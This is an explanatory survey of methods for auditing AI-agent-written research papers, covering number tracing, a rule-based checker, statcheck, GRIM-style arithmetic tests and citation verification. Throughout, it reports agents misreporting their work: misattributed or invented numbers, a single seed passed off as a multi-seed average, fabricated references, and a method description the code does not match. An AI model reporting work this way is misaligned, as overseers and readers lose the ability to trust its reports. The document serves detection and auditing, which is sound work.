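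Only one of ScientistOne's method sections doesn't match its code. It describes a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" in which a language model guides the search, but the code is a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. Meng and Pfister's summary uses the same phrase but attributes this kind of description to the rival systems. The verifier also failed to flag vague praise such as "near-optimal", because it has no logged value to compare it with.

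*EviGraph* (2026) describes a related design in which an agent keeps its claims and evidence in a graph as it works, so that it can find and repair weak links.

### Numbers that are in the files but belong elsewhere

Most agent-written papers have no tags, so the auditor has to look for each number's source afterwards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand in papers from *Into the Unknown*, and their labels show why the obvious method, searching the result files for the number, works badly.

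The labellers saw each number in its sentence or table cell, along with the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could open other files. They judged 158 numbers traceable and 53 unsupported, and the other 45 were settings or extraction errors. A search for the value alone accepted 208 of the 211 results, including 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. After correction for how the team drew its samples, the search accepted 95% of unsupported numbers in one sample and 87% in the other.

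Searching the files for each reported number does not catch misattributed numbers, because they are in the files. In one paper, a reported error of 0.045 was the standard deviation from a different ablation run. In another, the fidelity of 0.9992 reported for the proposed method was the baseline's. Agents also reported a single seed's result as an average over three seeds.

The problem is worse because a wrong number can match a result in the files by chance. Only about 1,000 values between 0 and 1 have three decimal places, so if a folder holds 5,000 such results spread evenly over that range, there is a more than 99% chance that it contains any given value. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

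This also weakens the finding that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed. An invented number would usually appear somewhere in the files by chance, and the labellers could then have classed it as misattributed. Stronger evidence of misattribution is that many of the matches were closely related to the claim, such as the right metric from the wrong run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches came from unrelated lines, such as timers, but they do not give a count for each pattern.

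The labels look fairly reliable. Two labellers agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both judged, although the first labeller had revised four labels after a consistency check with an AI assistant. When the first labeller judged 20 numbers again without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all toward misattributed, so the original labels may have been slightly lenient.

### The checker, step by step

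Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to get past the limits of a plain search. It handles one paper at a time, using fixed rules and no language model.

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits, and stores the surrounding text. For a table cell it stores the row label, column header and caption.
2. It lists every number in the agent's result files, with the file path and the label or line it sits in. The program ignores code, notes and the paper itself. An early version indexed a text copy of the paper, which let the paper serve as evidence for its own numbers.
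3. It finds the candidate sources, meaning the entries that round to the reported number. For a percentage, 0.0804 counts as a match for 8.04%. It drops candidates from long data dumps, since a summary figure rarely comes from one.
4. It scores how well the words around each candidate match the words around the reported number.
5. It repeats the search and scoring with up to ten decoys, which are nearby values in the same sentence. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself.
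6. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

With $C$ for the set of words around the reported number and $E$ for the set of words around the candidate, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Suppose nine words surround the number and four surround the candidate. If they share three words, the two sets contain ten different words, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. With one shared word, the score is about 0.10 and the candidate fails. Two shared words give 0.20, so the threshold is not very demanding.

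One paper in the sample reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. The labellers agreed with both decisions.

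The word score and the decoys catch different errors. On the 211 real results, the word score alone raised precision from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys did not improve it further. But the checker would have certified 18.9% of the deliberately altered values without the decoys, versus 1.3% with them. The decoys therefore matter most if an agent invents numbers that happen to resemble its real results.

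The checker skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts or years. In one real case from the benchmark, a paper claims 400 training epochs (passes over the training data) but the logs show 320, and the checker would miss this. It also can't determine whether the experiment behind a certified number was sound.

### Results, and a comparison with a language model

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable. Its coverage, the share of all results it certifies, was 23% after correction for the sampling. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the strict threshold before labelling anything, so they did not tune it to these labels.

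They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label each number, giving it the labelling guide, the surrounding text and the same three candidate sources that the labellers saw. The table covers the 129 results that the team had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among those | Precision | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
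| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The language model and the checker have similar precision, but only because the model accepted many more supported numbers, which offset its additional errors. Across all 211 results, the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. On a paper full of misattributed numbers, the model would accept many of them.

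An auditor can combine the two methods by running the checker first and giving the remaining numbers to the language model. When the model calls one of these traceable, it is right about 80% of the time, which is good enough to decide what a person should read first but not to confirm that the number is traceable. The model also sees only three candidates from the checker's search, and the right one may not be among them.

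### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker leaves most sound numbers uncertified. Of the 126 results it did not certify, 80 were traceable. A typical paper in the benchmark has about 147 numbers, so at 23% coverage the checker certifies about 34 and leaves 113. If 57% to 72% of those 113 are sound (the range across the two samples), an auditor who treated every uncertified number as an error would wrongly flag 64 to 81 of them.

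Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 sound numbers that the checker missed. In 13 cases, it found the right source, but the word score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and few of its words related to any one of them. In six, the number came from a dense grid of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the true source, often a log line or an entry with a generic label.

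The checker certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. It certified only 14% of Claude-Opus-5.5's numbers, although the benchmark's AI judge rated that agent's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about number tracing to each submission, so it may have checked a few headline figures that were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of Claude-Opus-5.5's uncertified numbers themselves. Some were sound numbers in crowded sentences, and the rest were numbers the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

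They conclude that the gap between agents reflects how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found nearly the same share of sound numbers in the labelled sample for GPT-5.6-Sol (50%) as for the other agents (49%). But the sampling explains much of that similarity. The team chose the numbers so that about 40% from each submission were certified, which pushes these percentages together whatever the true rates are. If the checker certifies 63% of all GPT-5.6-Sol's numbers with 92% precision, it must find at least 58% of the sound ones, which is more than the sample's 50%. Part of the gap may come from how clearly each agent labels its result files.

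## Checking reported statistics from the text alone

An auditor who has only the paper, with no code, logs or result files, can still find some errors because the numbers in a paper constrain one another. For example, a test statistic and its degrees of freedom determine the p-value, and the size of a group limits the averages it can produce. Most tools that use these constraints come from psychology, where researchers built them to find mistakes in articles by human authors.

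### statcheck

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result significant when p is below .05. Psychologists report the p-value next to the test statistic, which compares the effect with the noise in the data, and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. For example, a paper might report t(28) = 1.80, p = .03.

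The R package statcheck, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, converts an article to plain text and searches it for results in the format the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, such as "t(28) = 1.80, p = .03". It recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom and flags any mismatch. In this example, the correct two-sided p-value is about .083. Rounding can't explain the gap, because any t between 1.795 and 1.805 gives a p-value of .082 or .083. A one-sided test would give .041, which doesn't match either. Because .03 is significant at the .05 level and .083 is not, statcheck calls this a gross inconsistency.

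The program can't identify which number is wrong. The p-value may be a mistake, or the t-value may be a misprint for 2.29, which would give p = .03.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and extracted 258,105 p-values for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. About 9.7% of the p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Of the articles with readable results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%), which could indicate a bias toward significant findings, although most of the errors did not affect any conclusion.

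### The dispute over false alarms

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, one of Nuijten's co-authors, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 papers and posted a report on each one on PubPeer, a public forum for discussing research. Some of the reported errors were false alarms. The German Psychological Society (2016) asked anyone posting such reports to give authors a chance to respond first and to withdraw false alarms at once.

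Thomas Schmidt had pointed out in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that the main cause of false alarms is statcheck's inability to handle corrected p-values. Researchers who run three tests sometimes multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a lucky result. They report .03 for a test whose own p-value is .01, and statcheck flags it. Such corrections raise p-values, so they cannot explain a reported value that is too low, as in the t(28) example. An auditor can therefore start with the alarms where the reported p-value is below the recalculated one.

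The developers compared statcheck with a manual check of 1,120 results from 48 articles. *The validity of the tool statcheck* reports recall of 85.3% to 100% and accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings, and statcheck's website still quotes the accuracy figures. These rates cover only the 685 results (61.2%) that the program could read. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 34 of the 685 results were wrong by the manual check's standard, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 95.0% accurate.

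Precision is more useful to an auditor. In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, Pleunes (2025) reproduces the counts needed to calculate precision.

| Standard and setting | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check's standard, default setting | 34 | 26 | 57% |
| Manual check's standard, allowing for one-sided tests | 29 | 19 | 60% |
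| Stricter standard, default setting | 52 | 8 | 87% |
| Stricter standard, allowing for one-sided tests | 47 | 1 | 98% |

The stricter standard counts 18 more results as errors. Seven were reported as p = .000, which is impossible because a p-value is never exactly zero. The other 11 gave a corrected p-value with uncorrected degrees of freedom. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether sloppy reporting counts as an error. In an audit of an agent's paper it probably should, since the reader can't reconstruct the result either way, but it isn't evidence that anyone invented a number.

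Results that statcheck fails to read are a bigger problem. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings and found that it ignored results with a semicolon instead of a comma, degrees of freedom in square brackets, or an effect size before the p-value. It also ignored an impossible correlation of 1.2. Böschen cites a recalculation by Schmidt that puts recall at only 52%. This is the product of 85.3% and 61.2%, so Schmidt apparently counted errors in unread results as missed. An auditor who gets a clean report should check how many results statcheck read, which may well be zero for a machine-learning paper because such papers rarely use the APA format.

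PsychOpen, a psychology publisher, has run statcheck on all accepted research articles since 2017 and asks authors to correct any errors before publication. This seems a better use of statcheck than public reports, because the authors can explain a false alarm.

### GRIM

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check called Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, which needs only a mean and a sample size. For instance, the mean of 28 whole-number answers must be a multiple of 1/28.

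"The GRIM Test" uses a made-up study in which 28 people drink a soft drink and then rate, in whole numbers from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19. Multiplying by 28 gives 145.32, so the total must have been 145 or 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of answers has a mean of 5.19. The comparison group's mean, 3.87 from 27 people, is also impossible, because 104/27 rounds to 3.85 and 105/27 rounds to 3.89.

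The same passage reports t(53) = 3.56, p < .001. This result would pass statcheck, because the p-value fits the t-value. The t-value also follows exactly from the reported means and standard deviations, even though both means are impossible. Brown and Heathers regard that as a bad sign. Software normally calculates t from the raw data, so an exact match with impossible means suggests that someone typed the summary numbers into a calculator.

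For a mean $M$ reported to $D$ decimal places from $N$ whole-number answers, the test is whether a whole number lies in the interval

$$\left[(M - 0.5\times 10^{-D})\,N,\;\; (M + 0.5\times 10^{-D})\,N\right).$$

For 5.19 and 28 people, the interval runs from 145.18 to 145.46 and contains none.

The test catches fewer wrong means as the sample grows. When a mean from 28 people is reported to two decimal places, only 28 of the 100 possible endings can occur, so a random wrong mean fails 72% of the time. With 75 people, it fails 25% of the time, but an article with six wrong means would still have an 82% chance of at least one failure. From 100 people upward, every two-decimal mean passes. Questionnaires with several questions reach this limit with fewer people because the relevant number is people times questions, so 25 people who each answer five questions count as 125.

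Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles, of which 71 had means they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for 21 of the data sets, received nine, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

GRIM also raises false alarms when the auditor misunderstands the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several impossible means by treating each participant's score as one rating. The researchers replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. Ages recorded with decimals can cause similar false alarms.

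Scripts often drop trailing zeros, which can also hide an impossible mean. A mean of 3.4 from 16 people is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place, because 54/16 is 3.375. If the original value was 3.40 and the software printed 3.4, the mean is impossible.

### GRIMMER, SPRITE and DEBIT

GRIMMER extends the idea to standard deviations. If the answers are whole numbers, the sum of their squares must also be a whole number, and one can calculate that sum from the mean and standard deviation. Jordan Anaya proposed GRIMMER in 2016, and the R package rsprite2 uses a later version by Aurélien Allard that also handles scales with several questions.

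Suppose ten whole-number answers have a mean of 3.40 and a reported standard deviation of 1.23. The answers add up to 34, and their squares would have to add up to between 129.1 and 129.3. This is impossible because the sum of squares must be a whole number. It must also be even, because the total is even and a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. The nearest possible sums of squares are 128 and 130, which give standard deviations of 1.17 and 1.26.

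SPRITE searches for data sets that would produce the reported numbers. It starts from a set of answers with the reported mean, then moves pairs of answers in opposite directions until the standard deviation also matches. The auditor then judges whether the resulting data sets are plausible. For instance, a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 would require nearly everyone to choose 1 or 7, which is possible but hard to believe for most questions.

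DEBIT applies to yes-or-no data, where the mean and sample size determine the standard deviation. If 30% of 50 people answered yes, the standard deviation must be 0.46.

### Accuracy, differences and error bars

Accuracy in machine learning is also a mean of whole numbers, because each test item scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The GRIM test therefore applies, and the sample size is the number of test items multiplied by the number of seeds.

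Suppose a paper reports 87.43% accuracy on 500 test items. A single run can score 87.40% or 87.60% but nothing in between. Averaging over several seeds puts the possible scores closer together.

| Seeds averaged | Total answers | Possible accuracies nearest to 87.43% | Is 87.43% possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 87.40%, 87.60% | No |
| 2 | 1,000 | 87.40%, 87.50% | No |
| 3 | 1,500 | 87.40%, 87.47% | No |
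| 4 | 2,000 | 87.40%, 87.45% | No |
| 5 | 2,500 | 87.40%, 87.44% | No |
| 6 | 3,000 | 87.43% | Yes (2,623 correct) |
| 10 | 5,000 | 87.42%, 87.44% | No |

If the paper claims three or five seeds, some part of the description is wrong. The test set may be slightly larger than stated, since 438 correct answers out of 501 also gives 87.43%. The agent may have averaged a different number of runs or dropped items that the model failed to answer. The auditor should also check that the metric is plain accuracy, because averages over classes, F1 scores and partial credit can take different values.

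The test cannot detect errors in a percentage reported to two decimals if it is based on 10,000 or more total answers. It therefore can't check results from a single run on CIFAR-10, a common image benchmark with 10,000 test images, or from 500 items with 20 or more seeds. For percentages with one decimal, the limit is 1,000 answers.

An auditor can also recalculate every difference and average derived from the paper's tables. If a table lists 80.6% and 80.1%, a reported gain of 1.5 points can't be right, because rounding leaves the true difference between 0.4 and 0.6 points. Checking the units first can prevent a false alarm, since the same gain is also a 0.6% relative improvement in accuracy and a 2.5% relative reduction in errors.

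If a paper lists the result for each seed, an auditor can check the reported standard deviation against those results. With three seeds, the standard deviation is always between 50% and 58% of the gap between the best and worst results. If the seeds scored 80.2%, 80.6% and 81.0%, the standard deviation is 0.4 points. Papers often don't state which measure of spread they use, so the auditor should also try the alternatives. Dividing by three instead of two in the variance gives 0.33 points, and the standard error (the uncertainty of the average) is 0.23 points. A reported ±0.1 is wrong because it matches none of these.

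A reported spread across seeds can be checked even if the paper doesn't list each seed's result. On 500 items, each seed's accuracy is a multiple of 0.2 points, so three seeds either agree exactly or have a sample standard deviation of at least 0.12 points. A reported ±0.03 is therefore impossible, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

### Language models as readers

The arithmetic in these tests is easier to automate than finding the right inputs in a paper. Pleunes used language models to find the inputs and ordinary code to do the calculation. For statcheck, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read 40 articles three times each and found 805 of 869 results, at a cost of about two cents per article. Of its 64 alarms, 53 were correct by the manual check's standard and 60 by the stricter one, and it missed one error. The original statcheck found a much smaller share of results, but the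 two rates aren't directly comparable because Pleunes excluded eight articles whose tables were missing from the web versions.

The GRIM version, which used the larger GPT-4o, did badly. It flagged 117 means in 40 articles, including only 20 of the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked as impossible. Their notes are incomplete, so some of the other 97 may also be impossible. The main problem was deciding whether a mean came from whole numbers, but the script also struggled to match means with sample sizes given elsewhere in the text. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably do better. But an auditor who automates the accuracy test would also have to match results with sample sizes, and the sizes of the test sets and the number of seeds are often far from the results table.

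### Detecting fabricated tables

A language model can also judge whether a table looks fabricated, even if all its numbers are possible. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write papers on language processing with realistic headings and invented results, then compared 976 of them with 1,012 recent papers written by people.

Their detector uses a language model to measure how predictable a table's digits are and how predictable its headings are with the digits removed. The headings of real and invented tables looked much alike, but the digits in the invented tables were more often unusual for the kind of table they were in. The detector also checks simpler signs, such as whether neighbouring numbers have the differences and percentage changes that real comparisons produce. These patterns were less common in the invented tables.

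The detector gave a random fabricated paper a higher score than a random real one about 99% of the time. The rate fell to 88% for papers by GPT-5.2, which the detector had not seen in training. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye scored 66%.

In Huang and colleagues' data, every paper with invented results came from a language model and all the others came from people, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise machine-written tables. Because the data contain no machine-written papers with real results, the study doesn't show how often the detector would flag a paper by a research agent that did run its experiments.

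### Errors that these checks cannot detect

Invented numbers can be consistent with each other. An agent could claim that three seeds got 437, 440 and 434 of 500 items right, and report accuracies of 87.4%, 88.0% and 86.8%, a mean of 87.4% and a standard deviation of 0.6. These numbers pass every arithmetic test in this section, whether or not any run took place. Inconsistencies are even less likely if the agent invents the raw data, because standard software will then calculate means, t-values and p-values that fit together. An agent that fills a missing dataset with random values gets consistent statistics this way without intending to. Impossible values made up only 2.9% of the fabricated results in FabScore.

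The checks also miss most misattributed numbers. If an agent reports the baseline's accuracy as its own method's, the number comes from a real run on the same test set, so it has the right granularity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note more generally that consistency checks can't establish whether a number came from the run it is attributed to. The checks miss leakage and selective reporting for the same reason. The best of forty runs, for example, is a real result with correct arithmetic.

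## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claim

An auditor who can't see the agent's code or logs can still check its citations, because the evidence for them is in other publications. The auditor needs to check whether each source exists, whether the reference gives its details correctly, and whether the source supports the claim it's cited for. Software can often do the first two checks by looking up the reference. The third is harder because a person or program has to read the source.

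### Looking up a reference

Most lookups start from an identifier, such as an arXiv number or a DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article. The program opens the record behind the identifier and compares its title, authors and year with those in the reference, because a made-up reference can have a working link. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a conference paper that cites a non-existent article on AI for language learning, with a link that opens a real paper about a text encoder.

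If there is no identifier, the program searches for the title. Crossref holds the records that publishers submit with their DOIs, while OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar collect records from many sources. arXiv lists its own preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. Small differences in titles are common, so the program needs some tolerance. Sakai and colleagues score the similarity of two titles as

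$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(n_1, n_2)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one title into the other, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their lengths. They treat a reference as suspect if no title in their databases scores at least 0.9.

One of their examples shows how this rule fails. Semantic Scholar lists a real paper under the 60-character title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", but the full title continues "language generation tasks" and has 86 characters. A reference copied from the shortened entry is 26 edits away from the full title, so it scores only 0.70 and looks fabricated. If an agent changed "large" to "small" in the full title, the invented title would score 0.94 and pass unless the program also compared the authors.

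### Why checkers flag real references

In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his earlier audit, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved. The audit program had read the references from PDF files. It often captured extra text after a DOI, which made valid identifiers fail, and it found no references in 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it had called phantoms was fabricated. When İlter read the bibliographies from the LaTeX source and checked doubtful cases by hand, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. An auditor who has the agent's bibliography file should use it instead of the PDF.

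Even a correctly extracted reference can cause a false alarm. Many papers appear first as a preprint and later in a journal, sometimes with a different year or title. In a typical case, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) used the program RefChecker to check 26 reference entries and got 19 warnings, all about preprint versions or venue names. The chairs of the machine-learning conference ICLR found that their checker also flagged foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English (ICLR, 2026).

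Missing index entries are another common cause. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested checkers on references with 14 kinds of planted error, such as a false DOI, swapped authors or a title with one or two words changed. They also let language models search several databases. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, although real papers are routinely missing from some indexes. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details conflict with a record. A person should check references that are missing from only one database.

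The table gives their results for six set-ups. The last column applies the precision formula from earlier to a bibliography in which 2% of references are faulty, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Precision if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
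| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

The result in the last row is probably too good, because the team developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, and they call it an upper bound. The models working from memory also make more errors on newer papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of sound references from 2021 to 2023, but 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025.

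Existing tools have similar trouble on real documents. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, checked 104 references by hand, found 33 problematic ones, and ran five tools on all 104. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 but wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. RefChecker caught the most (32) and wrongly flagged 36 real ones.

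These checkers are more useful on some agents' papers, because the share of nonexistent references can be much higher. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, 42 of DeepScientist's 201 references did not exist. At that rate, about 72% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarms would be correct if its error rates stayed the same.

### Which wrong details matter

Auditors disagree about how to classify a reference to a real paper with wrong details. Sakai and colleagues count it as fabricated if at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, match no reliable source. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) count works that don't exist and works with substantially wrong author lists, but ignore differences in venue or year. The choice affects which checker scores best. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real works with wrong details as false alarms, their rule-based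 program overtook the two-stage version.

A wrong year usually needs only a correction, but wrong authors on a plausible title deserve a closer look because fabricated references often take this form. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and his automated author comparison flagged only two of them.

Wrong details can also come from the databases. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a non-existent paper that at least two published papers cite. Another entry omits the first author of a real report on safe exploration. An agent that collects its references from such databases may therefore cite a non-existent paper without inventing anything. People also copy reference entries without checking them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a survey in *GhostCite*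 (2026) in which 41.5% of 97 researchers said they did so.

### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100 confirmed fabricated references in 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that they appeared in 51 papers, about 1% of those scanned, while Kim and colleagues give 53. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells the tool it used, and Edward Tian, one of the report's authors, told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

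Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, report a much higher rate than GPTZero. They found at least two "likely" fabricated references in roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at the security conference USENIX Security. GPTZero counted only cases it considered confirmed, which may explain part of the gap. The two teams may also have used different definitions.

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. Their program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and they then checked the flagged papers by hand. They confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 154 were from EMNLP.

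Papers with more flags were more likely to contain a fabricated reference. Of the 2,256 papers with a single flag, 123 (5%) had one, compared with 17 of the 28 papers with four flags (61%) and all ten with nine or more. An auditor with little time should start with the papers that have several flags. The total of 295 is a minimum, because the screening covered only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and the researchers stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication.

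Conferences now act on these checks, but only after people confirm the flags. At ICLR 2026, at least three people reviewed each flagged paper before the chairs rejected any. ACL found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, and its chairs rejected them after confirming the automated flags by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, shows how much this step matters, as manual checks reduced 464 candidates to 30 fabricated references in 14 papers.

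Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, correct for false alarms statistically. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models became common. From this rise, they estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 fabricated references. The method suits a whole literature because the comparison removes ordinary mismatches if their rate stays stable, but it can't show an auditor which references are fake.

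### Links from commercial models and deep research agents

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that commercial systems cite. Their program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine. It classified a dead link as stale if a copy existed and as hallucinated if not.

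Across ten systems, between 5% and 18% of links did not work and between 3% and 13% counted as hallucinated. The hallucination rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents, which search in several steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3% and supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. All ten systems are now old.

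Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but their check would count a real page as hallucinated if the archive had never saved it. It also didn't count pages that block automated requests as failures. In a second set of questions, between 7% and 17% of links led to such pages, mostly at academic publishers, so the check is weakest on the links that matter most in a research paper.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a link checker to correct their answers, after which fewer than 1% of links were still confirmed dead. This improvement takes little effort, but a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

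### Checking support

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by van Dort and Heuss which found that a model may cite a passage it did not draw the statement from. A neat citation is therefore not evidence that the agent used the source, and the auditor has to read the source itself.

1. Isolate the claim. A sentence often makes several, and each needs its own verdict.
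2. Retrieve the full text, preferably in the version that the paper cites.
3. Find the passage that reports the finding, and read enough around it to know which people, data or conditions it covers. If an AI tool supplies a quotation, search for the exact words in the source. *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions about papers, automates this with a fixed rule, so a fluent answer with an invented quotation fails.
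4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or is silent.

Suppose an agent's paper says that "30 minutes of brisk walking a day lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg in adults" and cites a trial. The trial exists, the reference is correct, and the abstract says that after 12 weeks "participants who walked had a systolic pressure 6 mmHg lower than controls". The auditor then compares the trial's full text with each part of the agent's sentence.

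| Part of the claim | Passage in the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of brisk walking a day | Methods: 30 minutes daily for 12 weeks | Supports |
| Lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg | Results: 6 mmHg lower than the control group | Supports |
| In adults | Methods: 84 women aged 60 to 75 with high blood pressure | Partly supports |

Overall, the citation partly supports the claim. The trial does not show that the effect is the same in men, younger people or people with normal blood pressure. This reference would pass a lookup, and it might also pass a check by someone who read only the abstract, which mentions "participants" without describing them. The agent could correct the sentence by naming the group studied. But if it then used the 6 mmHg figure to simulate the whole adult population, rewording would not be enough, because the trial did not measure the effect in that population.

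The verdict would be "contradicts" if the trial had found no difference between the groups, and "silent" if it had measured only heart rate.

### How well automated support checkers do

Some AI reviewers, such as Skepthical, retrieve cited papers, while other systems only check whether sources support the claims. SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), tests whether the sources in a model's answer support its statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports their finding that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. These figures measure the quality of the models' citations, not SourceCheckup's accuracy.

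The best results come from narrow questions. In a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which the same paper describes, GPT-4 Turbo answered eight fixed questions about articles on cloud physics with 86% to 98% accuracy, measured against human-checked answers. An auditor rarely has such a list, because each citation raises a different question.

*Peerify* (2026) is closer to the auditor's task, although its claims are reviewers' statements about a paper rather than citations. A system must label each claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or not determined. The benchmark uses macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and weights the labels equally, so a checker can't score well by always choosing the most common one. On claims that the paper itself could settle, the best language models scored 0.45 to 0.50 out of 1. Older models trained to decide whether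 one text follows from another scored at most 0.24. One of them labelled 51% of the claims correctly but had a macro-F1 of 0.23, which suggests that it mostly chose common labels.

A benchmark's labels also matter. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) has three verdicts (supports, contradicts and not enough information), while the verification task in *PaperAsk* (2025) has only "supported" and "refuted". The walking claim fits none of these well, and a checker could reasonably call it supported. Before relying on a benchmark score, an auditor should check whether the labels include partial support, because claims broader than their source are easy to miss.

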